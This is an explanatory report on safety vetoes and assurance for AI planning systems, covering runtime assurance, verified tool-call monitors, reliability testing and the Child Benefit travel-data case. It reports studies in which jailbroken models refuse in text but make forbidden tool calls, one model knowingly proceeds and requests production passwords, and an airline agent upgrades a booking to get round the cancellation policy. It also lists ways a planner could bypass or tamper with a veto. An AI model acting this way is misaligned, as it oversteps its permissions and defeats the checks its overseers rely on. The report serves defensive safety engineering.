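# Safety vetoes on AI planning systems in business and government: what assurance each sector requires

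## AI planners, safety vetoes and what assurance means

An AI planner is a system that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal and proposes them or carries them out. A safety veto is a check, separate from the planner, that can stop a proposed action before it takes effect. Either software or a person can do the checking. Assurance means gathering and arranging evidence that the planner and the veto together are good enough to run real operations.

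Suppose a freight company runs a planner that reschedules deliveries. An accident closes a road, and the planner proposes moving three drops from one driver to another. The proposal is a structured message that lists a driver, a vehicle, the stops and the expected times. A second program checks the message before it reaches anyone's handset. It adds the new route to the hours the driver has already driven, gets nine hours and forty minutes, and blocks the message because the company's limit is nine hours. The three parcels stay at the depot and the old schedule stands. The planner then proposes splitting the drops between two drivers. Both totals are under the limit, so the second program passes the plan and the dispatch system sends it out.

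This case illustrates the terms used here. The check is a *hard veto* if nobody at the company can override it at that moment to send the first plan. It is a *soft veto* if the dispatcher sees a warning and can press "send anyway", or if the plan waits for a manager's approval. A *missed veto* is a harmful action that the check lets through, perhaps because the record of the driver's hours was out of date and the total came out too low. A *false veto* is a harmless action that the check stops, for example because it counted a ferry crossing as driving. The *safe state* is a condition that the operation can enter after a veto and stay in without harm. Here it means keeping the parcels on a depot shelf, which is safe for books but not for insulin. The *operating envelope* is the stated range of conditions and actions within which someone has shown the system to be acceptable. For this planner,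 it might be limited to this region, up to sixty vehicles, hours data less than five minutes old and no dangerous goods.

### Training, filtering and blocking

People use "guardrail" for at least three measures. A laboratory can train a model to decline harmful requests. An operator can filter the text that goes into the model or comes out of it. An operator can also block the model's actions, and in this report "veto" means only this last measure.

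AI laboratories have mostly meant the first two. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) summarises Google DeepMind's deployment controls as safety fine-tuning and filters. *Position* (2026) distinguishes such content filters from supervisors that check an agent (a model that acts through software tools), and warns that filters may not be enough when unsafe behaviour unfolds over several steps.

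Training alone might be enough if a model that refuses in words also refrained in action. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this on six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave each model mock tools for querying records or exporting documents in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals, then sent it requests for forbidden data, most of them worded as jailbreaks. Even with explicit safety instructions in the system prompt, models refused the request in their text but carried out the forbidden action through their tool calls in 219 runs.

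Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open-weight models on the same harmful requests in plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus added pressure. With tools but no added pressure, the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low figure makes it look safer than it is, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

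Neither experiment gives a failure rate that a freight company could use. Gupta and colleagues tested models without a planning module or memory, and their tool prompts named the tools to call. Cartagena and Teixeira counted almost any call to a sensitive tool as forbidden. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports some contrary evidence from a pilot. Fine-tuning on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals, plus 80 benign exchanges, cut harmful tool calls in three combinations of model and training recipe while preserving the benign behaviour tested. With the same recipe, however, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool on benign requests as well as harmful ones. The pilot used a single random seed, so it shows that text refusals can transfer to tool calls but gives little indication of how often.

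Even if training did transfer reliably, it would still be part of the planner, so a case that confuses the planner could defeat the safeguard too. A veto is worth having because it is separate. In the third arm of Cartagena and Teixeira's study, fixed rules between the model and its tools blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as without the rules (the test could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points), but leaks of personal data into their answers fell for all six models, by between 6 and 31 points under the neutral prompt. In one run, Claude correctly identified the prompt as a jailbreak in its reasoning trace, then decided to proceed and "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". It then requested four production passwords and keys. The rules blocked the reads, which would otherwise have succeeded.

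The same rules also fired on 3.8% of runs in which the user had asked only for permitted data. Some of those runs involved real overreach by the model, so the false-veto rate is lower than 3.8%. In one, the user wanted a single configuration setting, and the model fetched it and then requested the entire configuration file.

A veto must also come before the action it blocks, so a monitor that raises an alarm after a lorry has left is useful but isn't a veto. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) endorses the view that stopping an action before execution is often safer than filtering afterwards, because some harms are irreversible. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation.

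### Where the control sits

*AI Guardrails* (2024), a University of York white paper by safety engineers, considers whether the idea of guardrails is too simple and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. The standard tool in that field is the hierarchy of controls, which is also used in workplace safety. It has five ranks, and the higher ones depend less on people behaving well. The table applies the hierarchy to a drone near an airport, a triage chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care, and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

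| Rank | Drone | Triage chatbot | Sepsis adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination: remove the hazard | Inspect the site from the ground | Let the chatbot book appointments and leave urgency to nurses | Show trends only; clinicians set doses |
| Substitution: use something less dangerous | Fly a much lighter drone | Use a fixed questionnaire | Use a published dosing protocol |
| Engineering control: a barrier that needs no cooperation | A geofence that stops the drone at the boundary | A list of red-flag symptoms, outside the model, that transfers the patient to an emergency line | A pump that rejects doses above a set maximum |
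| Administrative control: rules, warnings, approvals | An on-screen warning; permission from the airspace authority | A nurse approves the advice | A clinician approves each dose |
| Protective equipment: lessen the injury | Helmets for people on site | A follow-up call the next day | Close bedside monitoring |

The last rank in the hierarchy of controls, personal protective equipment, fits software only loosely. The distinction between the third and fourth ranks matters more, because a hard veto is an engineering control and a soft veto is an administrative one.

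A single product can cross that line. The drone maker DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, with no-fly zones around places such as airports and prisons. In January 2025, as DJI (2025) announced, those zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones" in the United States, where the app alerts pilots but leaves the decision to them. DJI said it made the change because regulation had matured since 2013 and regulators hold the operator ultimately responsible. DroneDJ (2025) reported a worldwide rollout from November 2025 and said the service pilots had used to request unlocks was due to close by early 2026. The software update would have invalidated any operator's safety argument that relied on the geofence.

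Safety engineers also distinguish controls by where they act. *Intrinsic* controls change the planner itself, for instance through its training data or the penalties in its reward. *Extrinsic* controls, which include all vetoes, act from outside on what the planner receives or tries to do.

DJI's old geofence shows the appeal of extrinsic controls. It compared a drone's measured position with a map. Instruments can detect when a drone is in forbidden airspace without information about how its route was chosen, so testers can fly at the boundary from every side, and their results hold whether a person, a script or a neural network picked the course. Where harm can be measured from outside the model like this, assurance can depend on the control and require much less evidence about the planner.

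The triage chatbot is an intermediate case. A red-flag list can match the words "crushing chest pain" and transfer the patient at once. But the list checks only what the patient typed, and a patient having a heart attack may type "bad indigestion". The list should be tested separately, but the safety argument also needs evidence about the chatbot's advice.

An outside veto mostly fails for sepsis treatment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) discusses a system that supports sepsis treatment in intensive care and is trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). One hazard is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to a patient whose pressure is already high. An outside check could catch that error because the bedside monitor shows the patient's pressure. Most dosing errors are subtler.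 A dose somewhat too high for the patient does its damage over hours, mixed up with the damage from the infection, and no instrument can show that the dose is wrong when the system recommends it. A veto able to catch such errors would have to know the right dose, which would make it a second planner. If the designers trained both on the same hospital records, both could go wrong on the same patient for the same reason (a common-mode failure). Assurance therefore requires evidence about the planner itself. The paper accordingly treats the clinical claim, that the risk is under control, together with the technical claim, that training penalised the model for the risky recommendation.

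### Verification, validation and the assurance case

Verification checks whether a system matches its specification. Testers would verify the freight veto by running thousands of schedules through it and confirming that it blocks every total above nine hours. Validation checks whether the specification is right for the place of use. For the freight veto, this includes whether nine hours is the correct limit for these drivers and whether the figure includes the hour a driver spent loading. A veto can pass every verification test and still fail both of these checks. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* similarly notes that showing a guardrail ran does not prove safety.

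A British benefits check went wrong at the validation step. In August 2025 HMRC, the UK tax authority, began matching Child Benefit records against Home Office travel data and stopping payments to families who seemed to have left the country for good. No AI planner was involved, but the matching program acted as a veto on a proposed action, in this case a routine payment. According to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, the travel data included airline bookings that nobody had used. One family had turned back when their child had a seizure at the departure gate. A program can match such records without a software error and still stop the wrong payments, because a booking is poor evidence of emigration.

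An assurance case brings both kinds of evidence together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated place. When the subject is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Habli and colleagues quote the definition in a UK defence standard, which requires the argument to show that a system is "acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment". Because the argument is tied to a specific environment, a case written for one depot provides little assurance about another depot, and even less about a benefits office.

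An assurance case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then splits that claim into two branches. The first covers operation inside the defined context, roughly the operating envelope, where developers must show that they have found the hazardous scenarios and dealt with them. The second covers operation outside that context, where developers must show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and has a strategy for minimising risk while outside it. For the freight planner, the second branch might include the claim that when the hours data goes stale, the planner issues nothing new and the last approved schedule stands. The evidence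 would be a test in which someone deliberately cuts the data feed.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil and rail industries followed after disasters of their own. Habli and colleagues advocate safety cases but concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible. They also cite the review that followed the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise. Safety cases do at least make people write down their assumptions, so that others can challenge them.

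### Who bears the harm

Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, so someone must supply it from outside their method. To do so, they must establish who bears the harm of a missed veto or a false one, and all the later evidence must address that question too.

At the freight company, a false veto delays parcels, and the company bears most of the loss through refunds and lost customers. A missed veto puts a tired driver on the road, which endangers the driver and other people. Left to itself, the company therefore has a stronger incentive to reduce false vetoes than to look for missed ones.

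The Child Benefit check had this the other way round. A missed veto cost public money. A false one left a family without a payment it was entitled to, and the family could not take its custom elsewhere. "Stop and investigate" was a safe state for the Treasury only. HMRC later reversed the order, as The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reported: it would contact parents first and give them a month to reply before suspending anything. (Had the proposed action been a refusal of benefit, the claimant would have borne the missed veto as well.)

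The figures from this episode look good or bad depending on whose harm is considered. HMRC suspended 23,794 claims and by April 2026 had confirmed 59% of them as eligible, according to *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, a notice from the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK government spending. The roughly 14,000 claims stopped wrongly were more than half of those suspended, although the check can seem accurate because they amount to only about one in 500 of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million and a return on investment of 14 to 1, according to the full audit report, NAO's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026); government usually expects at least 3 to 1. HMRC also handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants. The auditors found that HMRC's performance metrics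 focused on compliance outcomes, and by those measures the first rollout could appear successful.

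## What can be proved about a veto, and on what assumptions

Engineers can sometimes prove that a veto will prevent a given harm whatever the planner proposes. The operator then no longer needs most of the evidence about the planner, but the proof depends on assumptions about the physical world, the data and the surrounding software, and the operator needs separate evidence for each assumption. The basic method comes from control engineering.

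### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified controller that performs well with a simpler, verified one. A monitor reads the system's state, such as its position and speed, and the command the unverified controller proposes. If the command is acceptable, a switch passes it on. Otherwise the switch hands control to the verified backup, which takes the system to a safe state. The switch can return control to the unverified controller once the danger has passed.

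A bare veto provides no backup action. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unverified controller was a person. A student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He was unconscious and couldn't respond to the recorded warning to pull up or to his instructor's shouts over the radio. The automatic collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Blocking the pilot's inputs would not have saved him, because the aircraft needed a recovery maneuver.

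The backup also determines when the monitor must act. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that are merely allowed from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so its state is allowed, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the system within the smaller set of states from which the backup can still reach a safe state without causing harm on the way, and then stay there.

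The safety proof is then short. The system starts inside the set. At each step, either the proposed command keeps it inside, or the backup takes over from a state where the backup is known to work. By induction, the system never causes the harm. Nothing in the argument depends on how the first controller chooses its commands, so engineers need not repeat the proof when they retrain it. (Hobbs and colleagues add that the method should increase confidence in a system, and that operators still need some confidence in the controller itself.)

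Take a vehicle moving at 10 m/s towards an obstacle. The brakes begin to work 0.5 seconds after the veto fires, and they then slow the vehicle by 5 m/s every second. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking *a*, the vehicle needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 m.

At 10 m/s, a veto that fires 8 m from the obstacle is too late. The vehicle covers 5 m before the brakes take effect, has 3 m left, and hits the obstacle at about 8.4 m/s. At 20 m/s the vehicle would need 50 m to stop, so the monitor has to measure speed as well as distance. If the monitor checks ten times a second, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 1 m between checks, and the trigger distance has to be 16 m.

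### Moving the proof to run time

In the original Simplex design, engineers prove before deployment that the backup works from every permitted state. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) says that a standard calculation can produce such a backup when the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, but that there is no direct method for other systems. The paper instead proposes checking one specific escape plan at every step while the system runs.

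The planner proposes a single command. A second controller, which may also be unverified, adds commands after it to form a sequence that ends somewhere safe, for example at a standstill. A decision module then simulates the sequence. If every state along it is acceptable, and would remain so if the last command repeated for ever, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

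Suppose the vehicle above is 30 m from the obstacle and the planner proposes holding its speed for one second. Holding for a second and then braking takes 10 + 15 = 25 m, so the module accepts. A second later the obstacle is 20 m away and the planner makes the same proposal. This would still take 25 m, so the module rejects it and carries out the braking it stored a second earlier, which stops the vehicle 5 m short of the obstacle.

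Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller outputs, provided that it starts with a safe stored sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected every proposal would meet this condition, so they also prove that the planner keeps full control if it always leaves a safe course of action available and the other controller and the decision module are ideal. In one case study, neural networks control fifteen aircraft crossing a circle. Two aircraft collide without the runtime check, but all fifteen stay at least 1,500 feet apart when it is used.

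This approach removes the need to verify the backup, but the simulation inside the decision module must match reality. Mehmood and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable because design-time proofs also need an accurate model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that predictions of a recovery manoeuvre become more sensitive to noise as the manoeuvre gets longer. A guarantee based on braking for three seconds is therefore easier to defend than one based on a ten-minute diversion.

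### From stopping distances to payments

AI planners in business mostly produce discrete actions such as payments, bookings and changes to records. A veto on these actions can fail in the same way as a monitor that looks only one moment ahead.

Suppose a company allows its planner to pay out at most £10,000 at a time and £40,000 a day. A veto that compares each payment with the £10,000 limit will pass five £9,000 payments in one day, a total of £45,000. To enforce the daily limit, the veto must keep state, in this case a running total. It then passes four payments (£36,000) and blocks the fifth.

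The total must be correct at the moment of each decision. Suppose three payments totalling £27,000 have gone out, and two more requests arrive together. If two copies of the veto both read £27,000 before either updates it, each calculates a new total of £36,000 and approves its request, and the company again pays £45,000. The veto must therefore check and record each payment as one indivisible step. It must also count payments it has approved but the bank has not yet settled, and payments other software makes from the same account.

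A spending limit also has an equivalent of stopping distance. Suppose the company also owes £9,000 in tax by five o'clock and faces a penalty if it pays late. Once it has spent £36,000 on other things, it is still within its £40,000 daily limit, but paying the tax would break the limit and not paying it would incur the penalty. To prevent this, the veto has to stop other spending at £31,000.

### A theorem that holds for any planner

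*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a rover that maintains an uncrewed lunar base and takes its plans from a language model. In the paper's main example, a module in a power unit has failed and the spare listed in the inventory doesn't work. The only working modules are in units that are switched on. Pulling one out permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs approval from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

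Their software records each relevant fact as true, false or undecided. A reversible action, such as reaching for a spare that may not be there, can go ahead unless one of its preconditions is known to be false. An irreversible action can go ahead only if every precondition is known to be true. Facts enter this record only from trusted survey data and measurements, so neither the inventory nor the language model's output can change it.

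When the planner proposes an irreversible action with an undecided precondition, the software looks for the least resource-intensive set of measurements, which can include a request to Earth, that would determine in time whether the precondition holds. If no such set exists, the rover stops in a "certified hold", which identifies the blocked action and includes a proof that no policy acting only on verified knowledge could carry it out during the rest of the mission.

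The theorem is that no irreversible action will run on a false precondition, for any planner and any inventory, however wrong. It holds if sensors return true values, the software's definite verdicts on whether an action worked are correct, actions change only what their descriptions list, and nothing changes between the last reading and the action.

The wording of the rule for irreversible actions matters a great deal. In 21,000 simulated trials with perfect measurements, Huang and colleagues' software executed no hazardous action. An alternative rule, which allowed irreversible actions unless a precondition was known to be false, led to one in about 7% of trials. A payments team faces the same choice between paying any supplier whose bank details nobody has flagged and paying only suppliers whose details somebody has confirmed. In the detailed simulation, the stricter rule often delayed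 the rover only briefly, since 17 of the 19 measurement plans it triggered consisted of one label reading, which took 5.7 seconds.

### Checking tool calls against written policy

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies proof to software agents that handle airline bookings, retail orders and files. People first have to turn the written policy into logic. A language model drafts the rules, and the researchers then check and complete them against the policy, clause by clause. Some rules are contracts for a single tool, such as a requirement that a payment be positive. Others constrain the order of calls. For example, before an agent cancels a reservation, it must call a tool that confirms the passenger has not flown any of the flights.

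Soteria uses these rules twice. Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan as a set of states with conditions for moving between them. A program verifier then checks that every call meets its contract, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the policy. One draft plan in the paper looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked it within 24 hours, and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks for flown flights.

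The agent may still depart from a verified plan, and the verifier sometimes fails to finish, so a monitor checks each tool call again at run time. It blocks a call if adding it to the calls already made would break a rule. This is the stateful veto needed in the payment example, except that it tracks the whole history of calls instead of a running total. For high-stakes work, Soteria also has a strict mode that blocks any call outside the plan. This mode will produce some false vetoes. For example, an agent halfway through a cancellation could not look up the customer's other booking, even though doing so is harmless.

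A veto on individual calls can't enforce some duties. For example, one file-handling rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The monitor can block a forbidden call but not an omission, so it checks this duty only when the task ends, after the agent has written the file. The plan check covers the duty in advance, but only if the agent then follows the plan.

The guarantee from He and colleagues holds if the tool contracts describe the tools correctly and every step the plan leaves to a language model produces the promised kind of result. The verifier accepts only plans without loops.

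### The veto must cover every route

These proofs cover only actions that pass through the veto. In computer security, a check that every action must pass through is called a *reference monitor*, a concept that became influential through a 1972 study for the US Air Force. It has four properties: the system invokes it on every action, nobody can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

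A payments veto can lack any of these. If it runs on new payments but not on changes to standing orders, the system doesn't always invoke it. If the planner holds the bank password, or can issue refunds through a separate tool, it can bypass the veto. If the planner can edit the database that stores the daily total, it can tamper with the veto. And if the veto is itself a large language model that judges each payment, nobody can analyse it completely. Similarly, model-based guardrails are easy to deploy but lack formal guarantees, according to He and colleagues.

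A "send anyway" button is also a bypass, so proofs of this kind apply only to hard vetoes. They can still include human approval. In the lunar system, pulling out a live module also requires approval from Earth, but the controller who grants it can't waive the other preconditions.

The veto must also keep working when the planner crashes or stops responding. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running unverified controllers on separate hardware so that they can't crash the decision module's operating system.

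### When the assumptions fail

A wrong specification is probably the most common danger for office software, because people have to write down in logic what a policy only implies. He et al. checked their 98 rules by hand and still found, while auditing their results, that some were wrong and others were missing. Soteria had no violations on 207 test tasks, but they counted violations against the same rules that the monitor enforced, so the count could not show that a rule was missing.

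One of their examples suggests what such a gap might look like. An agent without a monitor upgraded a passenger to business class so that the reservation would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. The researchers call this an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit. Soteria's monitor would have required the agent to check whether any flight had been flown, which it had not done. But the cancellation rule accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup shows to be in business class, and none of the seven rules on cancelling and modifying bookings forbids the upgrade. An agent could apparently satisfy all seven if it upgraded the passenger, looked up the reservation again and confirmed that no flight had been flown before cancelling.

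*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating model-generated specifications as candidates, which people and independent tools then check against the original requirements and the system's observed behaviour. These checks would catch a badly translated clause, but they are less likely to catch a loophole in the policy itself. To find a loophole, someone has to try to achieve a forbidden result through permitted steps.

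False measurements undermine a proof even when the specification is right. Huang and colleagues tested this by randomly corrupting sensor values. No hazardous actions occurred in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%, but they occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials at 5% and in 4 of 1,000 at 10%. The guarantee degrades slowly because a wrong reading does harm only if the system uses it to check a precondition of an irreversible action. In their more detailed simulation, 0.72% of sensed values were wrong, well below the 5% rate at which hazardous actions first appeared.

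That margin is encouraging for the rover but is little evidence about a company database. The rover exists only in simulation, and the trials drew each error independently, whereas database errors tend to occur together. If the payments veto reads its total from a copy of the database that is ten minutes out of date, every decision in those ten minutes relies on a total that is too low, and a fast planner can make hundreds of payments before the copy catches up.

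The model of the system's behaviour can be wrong too. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s² instead of 5, the vehicle needs 25 m to stop. A veto that fires at 15 m, which is provably safe on a dry road, then leads to a collision at about 7 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees become invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model, and suggest proving safety for a range of conditions instead of a single one. This causes false vetoes, because a trigger set for wet roads will stop the vehicle unnecessarily early on dry ones. Testing can help to set the trigger, but Zheng and colleagues stress that thresholds chosen this way rest on empirical evidence and are not formal guarantees.

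The model may also omit one of an action's possible effects. Huang and colleagues classify picking up and putting down objects as reversible, based on the normal effects of those actions. But in five of the 58 detailed runs under their rules, an item ended up off any support, and the rover could not pick things up from the ground. The theorem still held because it covers only actions on the irreversible list, but the item was lost. An office equivalent would be a "close account" tool that also cancels the customer's insurance. Soteria halts if a tool's result contradicts the tool's contract, but it can check this only after the tool has acted.

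### Operations with no safe state

All these designs assume that the system can stop somewhere without harm, as a car can by pulling over. Hobbs and colleagues give substitutes for machines that can't stop, such as a holding circle for an aircraft or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Some operations have neither a safe place to stop nor a substitute. A server halfway through moving a customer database may be unable to run on the old copy or the new one, and HMRC's suspension of Child Benefit was safe only for the Treasury.

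*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) criticises current AI guardrails because most of them make the system refuse when they classify an output as dangerous. Refusal offers no way to recover and is not always safe. For example, a car that declines to choose between two lanes keeps moving. The paper proposes a guardrail that predicts where a series of actions is heading and replaces a risky action with a safer one. This guardrail applies ideas from control theory to the AI model's internal representation of the situation, and it learns through reinforcement learning. In simulated driving and online commerce, it steered language-model agents away from collisions and bankruptcy without reducing their performance on the task.

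The guardrail supplies the backup that a bare veto lacks, but it lacks much of what made Simplex easy to verify. Because it has learned which situations are dangerous, the simple induction is no longer enough, and someone must also show that its predictions are accurate. It also chooses replacement actions, which makes it a second planner, and those actions can themselves cause harm. The simulation results are a reason to develop the method further, but they would have to be judged as experimental evidence.

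Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by acting earlier. The company with a tax bill did so by reserving £9,000. A team moving a database can keep the old copy running, and have the veto block its deletion, until the team has tested the new one. If no such arrangement is possible, the operator may have to exclude the operation from the planner's operating envelope.

Many safe states are temporary. An aircraft, for example, can circle only while it has fuel. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could circle to give people time to intervene, but their formal definition of safety requires the last command to remain safe forever. An operator who relies on a temporary hold therefore needs to show how long it lasts and who will take over before it ends.

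## How reliable a veto must be and how much testing shows it

When engineers cannot prove that a veto works, the operator needs to know how often it fails. Suppose a company's planner pays suppliers and updates their records. It proposes 2,000 actions a day, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, such as a payment to a fraudster's account. The veto must then stop 2 actions a day, or 730 a year. If it misses 1% of them, about 7 harmful actions a year go through.

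If a planning system proposes 2,000 actions a day and 2 are harmful, a veto that judges 99% of both harmful and harmless actions correctly will make just under 2 correct vetoes a day and about 20 false ones. Only about 9% of its vetoes will be right. The supplier can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, but staff who review the vetoes will find that most are mistakes, because harmful proposals are rare. If 1 in 10 proposals were harmful, 92% of the same system's vetoes would be right.

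### From a target to a number of tests

Suppose the company will tolerate one harmful action in ten years. The veto will face 7,300 demands in that time, so it may miss at most 1 in 7,300, or about 0.014%. That miss rate is 73 times lower than the 1% veto's.

The rule of three gives the number of tests needed to show this. If a veto passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. A veto with miss rate *p* passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, or about 5% when *np* is 3. A veto with a miss rate above 3/*n* would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of passing. To show a miss rate of at most 1 in 7,300, the company needs about 22,000 tests (3 × 7,300) with no failures.

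A single miss raises the requirement to about 35,000 tests. A veto that only just meets the target, missing exactly 1 in 7,300, has a 5% chance of passing the test. To have an even chance, the company must build one that misses no more than about 1 in 32,000, which is more than four times better than the target.

Short acceptance tests can look more convincing than they are. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI coding agents wrote 69 versions of a missile-interception program. The researchers admitted the 48 that passed 200 random tests and ran each on a million more inputs. By the rule of three, 200 clean tests show, with 95% confidence, only that a program fails less than 1.5% of the time. Twenty-seven of the admitted programs never failed, but the worst failed 10,469 times, or just over 1%. A program with that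 failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

### Finding representative harmful proposals

The 22,000 tests count as evidence only if they represent the harmful proposals the planner will really make. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) say testing is statistically valid only if testers select cases with exactly the probabilities they have in real operation and can reliably judge whether the system handled each one correctly. They think such testing can give strong evidence for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, a limit the company's target is already close to.

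The company could collect real cases through shadow operation, in which it records the planner's proposals without carrying them out. But at 2 harmful proposals a day, collecting 22,000 would take 30 years, and someone would have to recognise each one as harmful. Reviewing the actions that the veto stopped reveals false vetoes but not the harmful actions it passed. With a 1% miss rate, only about 1 in 99,000 passed actions is harmful, so an audit of 1,000 of them has a 1% chance of finding one.

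Testers therefore have to write most of the harmful proposals themselves, and they may leave out a whole category. Suppose that in 2% of real cases a fraudster has taken over a genuine supplier's email account and asked for a change of bank details. If the testers didn't think of this fraud and the veto misses every case of it, the veto can pass all 22,000 tests and still let through about 15 harmful actions a year.

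The tests must also be independent. If testers generate 22,000 cases by changing the names and amounts in 50 templates, they may have little more evidence than 50 tests would give, and 50 clean tests only show a miss rate below 6%. Fraudsters also change their methods when a payment fails, so last year's frequencies may not apply this year. Testers who attack the veto can find weaknesses that new methods might exploit, but their results don't measure its failure rate because they choose difficult cases.

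Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) conclude in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks. They recommend putting simpler guards around AI components, as the Simplex architecture does. A veto that is itself an AI model needs such a guard too.

### Safety integrity levels

The standard industrial scale for these targets comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety functions carried out by electrical and electronic systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. The measure of failure depends on how often the operation needs the safety function.

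| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Low demand means no more than one demand a year. If a planner on trial proposes 10 actions a week and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the veto faces about one demand every two years and belongs in the low-demand column. If the planner proposes 2,000 actions a day and the same proportion are harmful, the same veto faces 730 demands a year and belongs in the other column. A planner that responds to each veto by proposing a slightly different version of the same harmful action will add more demands.

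Using the wrong column can make a veto look far better than it is. The company's target of 1.4 misses in 10,000 demands falls within SIL 3 for low demand, but one harmful action in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which falls just short of SIL 1 for high demand. The ratings differ because a probability per demand doesn't reflect how often demands occur. The same veto would let a harmful action through about once in 14,000 years if it faced one demand every two years.

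To qualify for a level in the table, a veto must meet the number for that level and also IEC 61508's requirements for how engineers design and check the system.

### When planner and veto share a blind spot

Testing the planner and veto separately and multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the veto is no worse on the planner's mistakes than on the cases in its own test set. If that holds, a planner that is wrong 1 time in 1,000 and a veto that misses 1 harmful action in 100 would together fail no more than 1 time in 100,000.

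Suppose that 5% of the planner's harmful proposals fall in a blind spot that the veto shares, and that the veto misses all of these and 1% of the rest. Its miss rate is then

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

or about 6%, and about 43 harmful actions a year go through instead of 7. Perfecting the veto on all other cases would only bring that down to about 37. To meet the ten-year target, the blind spot would have to contain fewer than 1 in 7,300 harmful proposals, even if the veto never failed elsewhere.

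Testing the veto on the planner's own harmful proposals would reveal this common-mode failure because the tests would include cases from the blind spot in their true proportion. Tests from another source may miss it, especially if the testers write them with a similar language model.

Recent studies have found that language models share many errors, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers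 accounted for company. If a more accurate model is used for the veto, a larger share of its remaining errors may therefore match the planner's.

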